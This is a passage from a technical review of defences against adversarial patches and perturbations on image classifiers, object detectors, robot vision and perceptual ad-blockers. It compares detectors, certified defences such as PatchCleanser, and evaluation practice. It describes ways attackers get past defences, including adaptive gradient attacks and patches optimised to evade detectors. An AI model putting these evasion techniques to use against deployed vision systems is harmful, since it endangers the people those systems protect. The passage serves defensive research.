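Nobody appears to have published a stronger attack aimed specifically at HyperNeuron. The closest is an independent test in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a competing method, Z-Mask. Z-Mask combines several layers and looks for connected regions of high activation so that it can also cover the patch.

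HyperNeuron perfectly detected all of Rossolini and colleagues' ordinary patches. They then computed patches that had to mislead the model while keeping its activations low, and Z-Mask detected the effective ones better than HyperNeuron did. They suspect that monitoring individual features in one layer makes a defence vulnerable to attackers who know how it works.

They also ran the only test of HyperNeuron on printed patches, using the photographs in APRICOT as attacks and 1,000 ordinary pictures from the COCO dataset as clean examples:

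| Detector under attack | HyperNeuron's AUC | Z-Mask's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| RetinaNet | 0.980 | 0.987 |

So HyperNeuron's basic idea still works when the patches are printed and photographed. But the attacked and clean pictures came from different collections, so some of the separation between them may reflect differences in cameras or scenes. Photographs of the same places without the patches would have been a better control.

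Rossolini and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Z-Mask are better evidence for the trade-off than the ImageNet masks. They optimised patches both to mislead a street-scene model and to evade detection. Patches that completely evaded detection no longer damaged the model's output. However, as with HyperNeuron, the team that built the defence also designed the attacks.

*Jujutsu* (2021) locates an adversarial patch in the image. *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Illinois, treats the detection of targeted perturbations as a formal statistical test.

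*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to robots controlled by models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers computed one universal patch for each model and used it on ten simulated tasks. Like HyperNeuron, their detector averages the activations in a hidden layer, but it is trained on labelled frames with and without the patch. On one model, it caught 82% to 85% of the patched frames, with false alarms on less than 1% of the others.

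The researchers then tried the detector on harmless squares. It flagged 2.17% of the frames with a black square, 5.74% of those with a white one and 100% of those with random noise, so it had learned to recognise noisy texture more than attacks. Co and colleagues report no such control for HyperNeuron, which could have a similar weakness. That might explain why even very faint masks were so easy to detect on web pages, where any texture on a plain white background is unusual. If so, a publisher could set off constant warnings by putting a harmless texture on every page.

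### What should the software do after a warning?

Tramèr and colleagues objected to detection as a defence for ad-blockers two years before HyperNeuron. They considered detecting adversarial examples an unsolved problem, but argued that even a working detector wouldn't be enough. Publishers can make the model miss real ads or flag harmless content, so detecting an attack doesn't determine whether the ad-blocker should block the content.

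| The publisher's attack | The ad-blocker hides nothing on flagged pages | The ad-blocker hides everything that might be an ad |
|---|---|---|
| A mask that conceals ads | The reader sees the ads | The ads disappear, perhaps with other content |
| A honeypot | The honeypot fails, but the reader sees the real ads | The honeypot disappears and exposes the ad-blocker |

The policy of hiding nothing is especially easy to exploit, because a publisher could get every ad through with a pattern that triggers the detector, even if the pattern doesn't fool the model.

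HyperNeuron's results don't answer this objection. The ad-blocking test measured how well it separates attacked pages from clean ones. It didn't measure how well it separates masks that hide ads from masks that create false detections. On ImageNet, the setting that raises the alarm suggests whether the attack is a mask or a patch, but either form can serve either purpose. The number of boxes might help, since a flagged page with no detected ads probably has a mask that hides them, and one with dozens probably has a mask that creates false detections. However, a publisher could defeat this rule by combining a mask with a single honeypot.

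Detection would be more useful away from the reader's browser. An ad-blocking company could run HyperNeuron on pages it collects itself, identify the sites that use masks, and send readers a rule that removes the transparent layer. Co and colleagues make a similar case for detection in general, since it can show which input sources someone has tampered with. But publishers could then disguise the layer, which would revive the contest over page code that perceptual ad-blocking was supposed to end.

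The objection is weaker for a guarded building than for a machine working alone, which has no guard to call. A person wearing a patch wants to go unnoticed, so a warning that brings a guard to the screen defeats that purpose whatever the model's answer was.

Horiba and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it can be for a robot to recover even after a patch is detected. When their detector found the patch, the software weakened the hidden feature most closely associated with it. This raised the robot's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared in ten short bursts, but lowered it from 12.4% to 9.0% when the patch stayed in view. Telling the software exactly when the patch was present, as a perfect detector would, gave a success rate of only 7.4%.

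The same treatment was much more effective against an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, pasted in without optimisation. Ten bursts raised the success rate from 4.4% to 33.6%. The usefulness of a warning therefore depends heavily on whether the software has a good response to that particular attack.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but a single web page can require many checks. If an ad-blocker checks 20 frames independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

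1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A page-based ad-blocker checks fewer pictures, but it needs another screenshot whenever the reader scrolls.

| False alarms per check | One screenshot | Five screenshots | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

These figures assume that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. But pictures on the same page often share a style, and successive screenshots overlap, so false alarms would tend to cluster. Fewer pages would then have false alarms, but those pages would have more of them, and the average would stay at one per page of 20 frames.

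Most warnings would also be false if attacks were rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 carries a mask, and the detector catches 95% of masks but also flags 5% of clean pages. Among 100,000 pages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its warnings would be mistaken. An ad-blocker that changed its behaviour after every warning would mostly disrupt ordinary pages.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a 20-frame page to 5%, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per frame, roughly a twentieth of the rate Co and colleagues allowed for each setting on ImageNet. They don't report how many attacks HyperNeuron would still catch at that rate.

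## Can a patch be found and removed, or its effect ruled out by proof?

Software can find and erase many adversarial patches, and for some pictures it is possible to prove that no patch below a certain size would change the model's answer. Both defences depend on the attacker changing only one small region of the picture, so they can help against a printed sticker but do almost nothing against a faint mask over a whole web page.

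### Finding and erasing a patch

A defence that locates the patch can paint over it and run the model again, so the software gets an answer as well as a warning. Jedi, a method from 2023, does this by looking for unusually busy texture. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe its steps:

1. Slide a small window across the picture and compute the entropy of the pixels at each position.
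2. Set a threshold, based partly on this picture and partly on clean ones, and keep only the windows above it.
3. Discard the scattered windows and keep the dense clusters.
4. Use a small network, trained on the shapes of patches, to turn the clusters into a complete outline.
5. Fill in the outlined area and run the model on the repaired picture.

Sun and colleagues applied the same entropy formula to neurons, but here it measures how varied the pixel values are. In an 8 by 8 pixel window, the entropy is 0 if all 64 pixels are identical, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two values, and 4.16 if all 64 values are different.

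Suppose the threshold is 3. A plain wall scores 0.5 and a coat 2.1, so step 2 drops both. A single leaf scores 3.3, and a block of 20 neighbouring windows on a patch scores 3.9. Both pass step 2, but step 3 drops the leaf because it stands alone. A whole hedge might pass both steps, and Jedi would then paint over it.

Other defences use different cues. Themis looks for dense areas of strong activation in the model's first convolutional layer, covers each one in turn, and treats it as a patch if the model's answer changes. Local gradients smoothing blurs areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Segment and Complete trains a separate network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to find regions that don't fit.

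These methods differ widely in speed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that Segment and Complete took 44 milliseconds per picture, while DIFFender took about 12 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car. All of these methods can miss a patch that blends in with its surroundings.

### SpaNN: many thresholds instead of one

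An attacker who knows a defence's threshold can try to stay just below it. SpaNN, a detector that Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed, checks how the picture's activations change across 20 thresholds instead of relying on one.

SpaNN adds up the features of the model's first convolutional layer to get one grid of activations. It then sets 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the largest activation in steps of 5%. At each threshold, it keeps the activations at or above that value and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. It records the number of activations left, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies. A small network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

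Suppose a clean picture has ten activations, from 1 to 10, and a patch raises the top three to 18, 19 and 20. The number of activations that reach each threshold is:

| Threshold | Clean picture | Patched picture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the largest | 8 | 6 |
| 50% of the largest | 6 | 3 |
| 75% of the largest | 3 | 3 |

A defence that used only the 75% threshold couldn't tell these pictures apart, but the two columns fall at different rates. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found this difference in real pictures too.

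They tested SpaNN on equal numbers of clean and patched ImageNet pictures, counting only patches that had fooled the classifier. Guessing would score 50%:

| Patches per picture | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| Two | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Four | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% |

Themis did slightly better with one patch but much worse with more, because its design assumes there is at most one. When the patches hid people and other objects from YOLOv2, SpaNN's accuracy with one patch was 86% to 90%, depending on the dataset.

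The ImageNet patches were per-input attacks, so the researchers also tested a universal patch, aimed at the class "electric guitar". It was 50 pixels square, about 5% of the picture. They trained SpaNN on a different patch and report that it still detected one, two or four copies of the guitar patch well, though they give only graphs. But a single guitar patch fooled the classifier on just 21.5% of pictures, compared with 89.6% for the per-input patches. Because the graphs include all the failed attacks, they are weak evidence of how well SpaNN detects universal patches that work.

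Person detection provides better evidence, since there one patch has to work on everybody. Thys and colleagues' patch succeeded against YOLOv2 on 80.9% of the test pictures, and SpaNN distinguished patched pictures from clean ones 97.6% of the time. However, SpaNN had been trained on patches made by the same method.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested how much SpaNN depends on known patches by training a version on only clean pictures and random numbers. With one patch per picture, its accuracy on ImageNet was 93.8%, compared with 96.6% for the normal version. On one of the two object-detection datasets, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 84.2%.

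SpaNN's designers also computed patches both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's score. The more weight they gave to lowering the score, the fewer people the patches hid, and the patches lost this effect faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. That fits the trade-off Rossolini and colleagues found with Z-Mask, although in both cases the defence's own designers carried out the attack. SpaNN has to be retrained for each model and type of picture, and it only detects that a patch is present. Its designers suggest that the clusters could also help to locate and remove the patch, but they haven't tried it.

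### Patches that were not in the training data

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested more directly whether a detector trained on one universal patch can recognise others. They took ten patches from the public collection that includes the electric guitar patch and pasted each onto 2,000 pictures from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. An existing network converted each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier learned to label the list "clean" or "patched".

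Kumar and Agarwal's best combination was about 99% accurate when the training and test pictures carried the same patch. When they trained the classifier on one patch and tested it on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding ordinary image noise, such as a poor camera might produce, lowered these figures by 5 or 6 percentage points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security".

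A developer would train on many patches, so a finished product would probably exceed 77% accuracy. On COCO, average accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. But accuracy on ten old patches doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a new one. Like SpaNN, this detector doesn't locate the patch.

### PatchCleanser: trying every position

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to defend a classifier without recognising the patch at all. PatchCleanser covers part of the picture with a blank square and checks what the classifier makes of the rest. If it tries enough positions, at least one square will hide the whole patch. (Xiang and colleagues call the squares masks, but they have nothing to do with the adversarial masks that attackers lay over web pages.)

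Trying every position would take far too long, since a square of 24 by 24 pixels fits into a picture of 224 by 224 in about 40,000 places. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger squares that overlap. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and each square starts s pixels after the last, the squares need a width of

p + s − 1

For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 2% of the picture, a grid of six by six squares works with s = 33 and a width of 64. The first square in a row covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at 63, so the first square hides it. If it starts one pixel further along, the second square does. With only 36 squares, each one has to hide about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch.

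PatchCleanser then works as follows.

1. Put each blank square on the picture in turn and run the classifier on all 36 versions. If every answer is the same, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each version whose answer differs from the majority and add every square to it as a second cover. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no version passes step 2, return the majority answer.

In an example with four squares, a stop sign carries a patch that makes the classifier label it "yield", and only square 2 hides the patch.

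| Square | Answer | With a second square added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yield | Not tested (majority answer) | |
| 2 | stop | Always "stop" | PatchCleanser returns "stop" |
| 3 | yield | Not tested (majority answer) | |
| 4 | bus | Changes to "stop" when square 2 hides the patch | Rejected |

#### Why checking every pair is enough

A developer can prove that PatchCleanser will withstand any patch of the assumed size on a particular picture. They cover the clean picture with every possible pair of squares in turn, run the classifier each time, and compare its output with the correct label. If the classifier is right for every pair, PatchCleanser will return the correct label whatever the patch looks like and wherever the attacker puts it.

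The proof rests on one fact. Once a square hides the patch, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with the same square on it, and the developer has already checked that picture. PatchCleanser could only return a wrong answer at one of its three steps, and each is impossible:

- **Step 1** would require all 36 versions to give the same wrong answer. But at least one square hides the patch, and that version gives the right answer.
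- **Step 2** would require a wrong answer to survive every second square. But one of those squares hides the patch, which leaves a pair the developer has checked, so the answer changes to the right one.
- **Step 3** would require a wrong majority and no version that passed step 2. But the version whose square hides the patch gives the right answer, so it differs from the majority. Adding any second square leaves the answer right, so PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

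With 36 squares, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. The developer must also check each square alone, which makes 666 runs of the classifier per picture. In everyday use, a clean picture often needs only the 36 runs of step 1.

### How many pictures can PatchCleanser certify?

Xiang and colleagues' best classifier, a vision transformer, was 84.8% accurate on ImageNet with no defence. With PatchCleanser, it gave these results:

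| Largest patch (pixels) | Share of the picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 × 22 | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 39 × 39 | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | Over 80% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | Over 80% | 20.5% |

For patches covering 2% of the picture, the best earlier method certified 26.0% of pictures and correctly classified only 54.6% of clean ones. PatchCleanser loses almost no accuracy on clean pictures because it works with any classifier, including the best available.

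Brown and colleagues' toaster patch had to cover about 10% of a picture to succeed 90% of the time, and at roughly that size PatchCleanser certifies fewer than half of the pictures. But PatchCleanser's accuracy against a universal patch could be higher than its certified accuracy, because the proof also covers attacks tailored to a single picture.

#### What the proof assumes

The guarantee covers only patches up to a size the defender chooses in advance. This is a problem for cameras because a patch fills more of the picture as it gets closer. In a widescreen picture with a 60° field of view, Thys and colleagues' 40 cm patch covers about 0.9% of the area from 5 metres away and 5.3% from 2 metres. The defender can allow for this by assuming a larger patch, which lowers certified accuracy but barely affects clean accuracy.

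The standard proof also assumes one square patch. Xiang and colleagues extended it to any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the picture, from a square to a thin line across the whole width. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. With two patches of 1% each, certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. A proof against two patches has to check sets of four squares, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four from 36.

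Even the standard version is slow, averaging 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 squares, while a camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Using fewer, larger squares cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video or running the classifier on several graphics processors at once.

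### Results from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser is still the usual point of comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls it the state of the art for pictures with one label and extends it to classifiers that list several objects in a picture.

#### Traffic signs

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with normally trained classifiers. A blank square over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With their smaller classifier, PatchCleanser couldn't certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs.

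They solved much of the problem by training the classifiers on signs covered with random pairs of PatchCleanser's squares, with extra weight on the centre. For patches covering 2.4% of the picture, this raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0% without changing the proof. With PatchCleanser running, the better classifier's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. A normally trained classifier without any defence had a clean accuracy of 99.2%.

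Saxena and colleagues also attacked that classifier with patches computed for each picture. Under this attack, PatchCleanser slightly lowered the accuracy of a normally trained version, from 76.6% to 74.6%. The retrained version scored 85.7% with PatchCleanser. The patches targeted the undefended classifier, so a better attack could lower that score, but not below the certified 60.0% on the same pictures. The researchers used 2,000 test pictures, trained each classifier once and didn't print any patches.

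The gap between certified and measured accuracy isn't always this wide. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several defences that guarantee only a warning about a patch. On ImageNet, the share of images with a certificate was close to the share the defences protected in real attacks. The gap was wider on traffic signs.

#### A higher figure that needs caution

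*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% for patches covering 2% of the picture. It skips PatchCleanser's second round. It arranges the squares so that exactly six of them hide each possible patch, then returns whichever answer appears exactly six times. If no answer does, it returns the majority answer.

The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the squares cover every patch often enough, but not that this voting rule picks the right answer. Suppose the classifier answers "stop" under six squares that hide the patch, and also under a seventh that leaves it visible. "Stop" now appears seven times, so the rule returns the majority answer, which could be "yield". PatchCleanser's second round rules out such failures. Xiang and colleagues had found that another single-round method could certify 74.3% of pictures if it only had to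 detect an attack, so 75.5% may be closer to what one round can guarantee for detection than for recovering the label.

The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful, because CertMask needs many more squares than PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's work grows linearly with the number of squares, while PatchCleanser's grows quadratically. But by their formula, the setting behind the 75.5% figure needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 squares, which is more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 runs.

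#### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set with known labels. A car's software doesn't have the right label for a picture taken on the road, and the picture may already contain a patch. The software could use the classifier's own answer as the label and check every pair of squares, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check always fails when a patch has changed the label of a picture PatchCleanser could certify. The square that hides the patch restores the right label, so the answers disagree.

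MRCert checks combinations of up to four squares and uses different rules for pictures that appear clean and pictures that appear patched. It can prove that the label it returns is right even when the patch is already there, and it did so for 35.1% of ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none. MRCert's guarantee assumes that the picture contains at most one patch.

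#### Object detectors

Proofs are harder for object detectors, which must find every object rather than choose one label. ObjectSeeker, a certified method from 2023, draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out one side and then the other, running the detector on what remains each time, for 120 extra runs in total. It then adds any new objects to those found in the full picture. The lines don't depend on the patch's size, but the method assumes there is only one patch.

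If someone holds a patch in front of their chest, a horizontal line above it leaves their head and shoulders visible, and the detector must recognise a person from those alone. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against one type of patch that hides people from YOLOv3. ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 0.32 to 0.69, while the best defence without a proof reached 0.87. These measured scores don't show what share of people ObjectSeeker could certify.

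### Could these proofs protect an ad-blocker?

A patch proof gives no protection against the publisher's page-wide mask. The proof holds only if a blank square hides every pixel the attacker has changed, and the mask changes pixels across the entire page. Two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel squares hide at most 16% of a picture, so at least 84% of the mask would remain. The classifier could then give the same wrong answer for all 36 versions, and step 1 would return it. An ad-blocker that classifies each image separately, like Percival, has the same problem, because the ad network can change every pixel of its ad.

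ObjectSeeker is more promising against a perturbed strip. On the BBC's pages, Tramèr and colleagues hid an ad by altering a strip of background directly below it that covered about 2% of the screen. ObjectSeeker could blank out everything below a line near the top of the strip, which would remove the perturbation and leave most of the ad. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, 30 evenly spaced lines are about 35 pixels apart, so the blanking would remove at most 35 pixels from the bottom of the ad.

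Nobody appears to have tried this, and it may not work well. The imitation of Sentinel relied heavily on the layout around an ad, so blanking out much of the page could make the model miss the ad. The model takes two-thirds of a second per screenshot, so 120 extra runs would take about 80 seconds. A publisher could also add a second strip above the ad, which would break the assumption of a single patch.

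ObjectSeeker wouldn't help against a honeypot in a footer. It is designed to recover objects that a patch has hidden, so it keeps everything the detector finds on the full page, including the honeypot. An ad-blocker could instead ignore any box that disappears when another part of the page is covered. That might expose a footer that creates a false detection elsewhere, but it wouldn't expose a honeypot inside the footer, because covering either a honeypot or a real ad makes its box disappear. A publisher could also exploit this rule to hide a real ad by adding a strip that raises the ad's score. The ad's box would then disappear when the ad-blocker covered the strip, and the ad-blocker would ignore the ad as a false detection.

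The single-region assumption fits the Facebook attack better, because a user who wants the ad-blocker to hide someone else's post can change only their own image. But that attack also works by creating a false detection, which ObjectSeeker would keep.

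## How should a defence be tested?

Developers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, on pages or scenes neither side has seen, and measure its drawbacks as well as the attacks it stops. Few published tests do all of this. Conclusions also depend heavily on what researchers count, so two careful teams can disagree about the same defence.

### Requirements for web pages and for cameras

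A test needs pages that weren't used to compute the perturbation, because otherwise it can't show that the perturbation is universal. It also needs attacks that weren't used to train the defence, because otherwise it shows only that the defence recognises the attacks it was trained on.

| | Perceptual ad-blocker | Camera facing a patch |
|---|---|---|
| New material | Sites and ads that the attacker didn't train on | Places, people and objects that the attacker didn't train on |
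| Attacks that cause misses | Masks, altered strips and altered ads | Patches that hide a person or a sign |
| Attacks that cause false alarms | Honeypots, and images that get other users' posts blocked | Patches that create objects that aren't there |
| Clean accuracy | Ads found and content wrongly hidden on unaltered pages | Accuracy on unaltered scenes, including harmless busy textures |
| Delay | Time to check a whole page on an ordinary computer | Time per frame on the hardware the product will use |
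| Sizes and positions | Several window sizes, scroll positions and altered regions | Several patch sizes, positions and numbers of patches |
| Physical trials | Not needed, but the attack should run in a real browser on several monitors | Needed for any claim about physical safety, with a plain patch of the same size for comparison |

A study has to include both kinds of attack because a defence can easily do well against one by giving up on the other.

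A defence should be tested on several patch sizes because locating a patch and protecting the object behind it are different tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more accurately but were worse at restoring the detection of people. Erasing a larger patch probably leaves less of the person visible.

Digital tests can't replace physical ones. A defence may get credit for stopping a patch that would have failed anyway once printed, or it may work on stored images but fail under real lighting.

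### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) consider it necessary to attempt such an attack on any proposed defence. The attacker has to respect only the agreed limits, such as the size of the patch. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

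Many early defences failed against adaptive attacks because they made the attack harder to compute without making the model harder to fool. Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Pixels at 120 and 121 both become 128, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, which stops an ordinary gradient attack. But moving a pixel from 113 to 111 changes its rounded value from 128 to 96, a change 16 times larger. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then use the result to attack the real system.

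Randomised defences have a similar weakness. If the software blurs each picture by a random amount, the attacker can average the gradients over many blurs, just as the maker of a printed patch averages over many viewpoints.

Other defences look for a trait that earlier attacks happened to have. Zheng and colleagues note, for example, that an attacker can get past local gradients smoothing by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the patch smoother.

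A weak adaptive attack isn't an adequate test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target. This is a good reason to discount a defence that only its designers have attacked, as is the case for most defences against universal perturbations.

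The test of SpaNN, the detector that uses 20 thresholds, shows how designers can at least make a serious attempt. Byrd Victorica and colleagues computed patches to minimise

(1 − γ) · L + γ · S

where L is low when the patch hides people, S is SpaNN's detection score, and γ sets the balance between them. They tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and made five patches for each. Trying only one value could have produced a patch that was easy to detect or one that hid nobody, and either would have made SpaNN look better than it was.

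A tester can check for a faulty attack by letting the attacker replace the entire picture. If the attack still fails, it is faulty, and its failure when it can change only part of the picture is no evidence that the defence works.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also suggest running several attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 60 of a set of 100, and attack B fools it on images 41 to 100. Each succeeds 60% of the time, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds every time. This rule suits per-input attacks, but it can overstate the danger of universal perturbations, because a person wearing a printed patch can't swap it for another whenever the scene changes. If A and B were patches, the fair figure would be 60%, the rate of the best single patch.

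### What counts as a successful attack?

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 attacked inputs and discards 950, and the model misclassifies 40 of the other 50. The attack has succeeded on 4% of all the attacked inputs, or on 80% of those the detector kept. The 4% figure is more useful to a website that wants to know how many harmful uploads will get through, while the 80% figure matters to someone deciding whether to trust an input because the detector accepted it.

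Reports of HyperNeuron's results can easily confuse the two kinds of figure. Co and colleagues define the attack success rate as a share of the inputs that the detector didn't flag, but their numbers fit only a share of all inputs. Their undefended model labels about 761 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly. With the mask setting, which flags about 50 of the 1,000, they report a clean performance of 73.55%. If that were a share of the remaining 950, about 699 pictures would be correct, so the detector would have removed 62 correct pictures while flagging only 50 in total, which is impossible. As a share of all 1,000, the figure means a loss of about 26 correct pictures, which is possible.

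Testers also have to choose whether to include attacks that failed to fool the model. Themis did slightly better than SpaNN among successful attacks on ImageNet pictures with one patch. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted only failed attacks, Themis's accuracy dropped from 97.7% to 59.2%, while SpaNN's stayed at about 96%. Themis relies on a change in the model's output, so it is unlikely to detect a patch that doesn't cause one. This hardly matters for a car that needs to read a sign correctly, but a security guard would want to know that someone had tried to fool the system.

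Ad-blocking studies can count either ads or pages. If a mask hides 27 of 30 ads on 20 pages, and the other three are on different pages, it hides 90% of the ads but hides every ad on only 85% of the pages. Co and colleagues also counted the pages on which the number of detected ads fell, which can include a page where the ad-blocker still finds one of two ads.

The way a study averages its results can matter just as much. To measure how accurately a defence locates patches, Zheng and colleagues divide the area where the true and predicted patches overlap by the total area that either covers. Suppose a defence marks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one picture and misses a 100-pixel patch in another, with no false marks in either. The scores for the two pictures are 0.9 and 0, so the average is 0.45. If the study pools the pixels from both pictures first, the score is 9,000/10,100,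 or 0.89, even though the defence missed the smaller patch completely.

### How much can 20 trials prove?

The page-wide mask hid every ad in 20 test screenshots, but this doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. A lower true rate p would still produce 20 successes in a row with probability p²⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the solution of

p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

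The result is compatible with a true rate of about 83%. For 19 successes in 20, the interval is about 75% to 99.9%, so a single failure makes less difference than the change from 100% to 95% suggests.

| Successes, with no failures | Lower limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 69% |
| 20 out of 20 | 83% |
| 72 out of 72 | 95% |
| 368 out of 368 | 99% |

These limits assume independent trials, which pages from the same site are not. Tramèr and colleagues took two pages from each site. Pages from one newspaper share fonts, colours and much of their layout, so a mask that fails on one will probably fail on the other. Statisticians often allow for this by replacing the number of trials n with an effective number

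n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of pages per site and ρ is the correlation between results on the same site. With 20 pages, two per site and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 13.3 and the lower limit falls to about 76%. If both pages always gave the same result, there would really be only ten trials, and the limit would be 69%. The data can't show which correlation is right, because every trial succeeded.

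The attacks on the BBC's sports pages are an extreme case, because all twenty pages come from one section of one site. They are reasonable evidence about that section, but they amount to a single trial of whether the method would work on other publishers' sites. A larger test should therefore add new sites before it adds more pages from the same sites.

The same problem affects video tests of patches. More frames of the same people don't show how a patch works on people in general, so a tester needs to film more people.

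### Eleven patch defences under the same conditions

Separate studies of patch defences are hard to compare because they use different patches, sizes and detectors. A 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues put 11 defences through the same tests. The team used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then pasted these into pictures from two public collections, INRIA-Person and COCO, to make a dataset of 94,000 attacked pictures. The patches were universal, and some were designed to hide people and others to create false detections.

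The evaluation measured the average precision of person detection, the attack success rate, how accurately each defence located the patch, and the time per picture. The table ranks the nine defences without proofs against patches that hide people. With no defence, average precision was 0.31.

| Defence | Mean average precision | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| PAD | 0.76 | 0.41 |
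| NAPGuard | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Jedi | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Z-Mask | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| DIFFender | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The top three defences perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet does clearly better in its worst case, which matters more if the attacker can choose the patch. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like ordinary pictures, was also among the fastest. PAD relies on a large image-segmentation model and took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

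NAPGuard, an object detector trained to find patches, located them most accurately. NutNet was only average at this, but attacks succeeded least often against it. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise judging a defence by whether the detector finds the person once the defence has been applied, rather than by how well the defence finds patches, the measure some earlier papers used.

They also report that natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, get past defences more easily, but in these tests such patches were also much weaker attacks. The Segment and Complete defence raised the detector's average precision in finding people from 0.34 to 0.52 against Thys and colleagues' patch. It made no difference against GNAP, a natural-looking patch, but average precision was 0.73 even without the defence, far higher than the defended score against the other patch.

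#### New patches and real scenes

Training on a wider range of patches helped. The team retrained three of the defences on part of the new dataset and tested them on two clothing patterns left out of training. On one of these patterns, average precision rose from 0.04 to 0.71 with Segment and Complete, but only from 0.18 to 0.22 with Ad-YOLO. Clothing is likely to remain difficult to defend against, because a pattern can cover much more of the body than a single patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world.

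For the physical trials, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. The patches became less effective with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch was turned less than about 30° away from the camera. Methods that had done well on stored pictures generally did well here too. PAD fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which hides them from the detector just as the attacker intended.

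#### Adaptive attacks on the same defences

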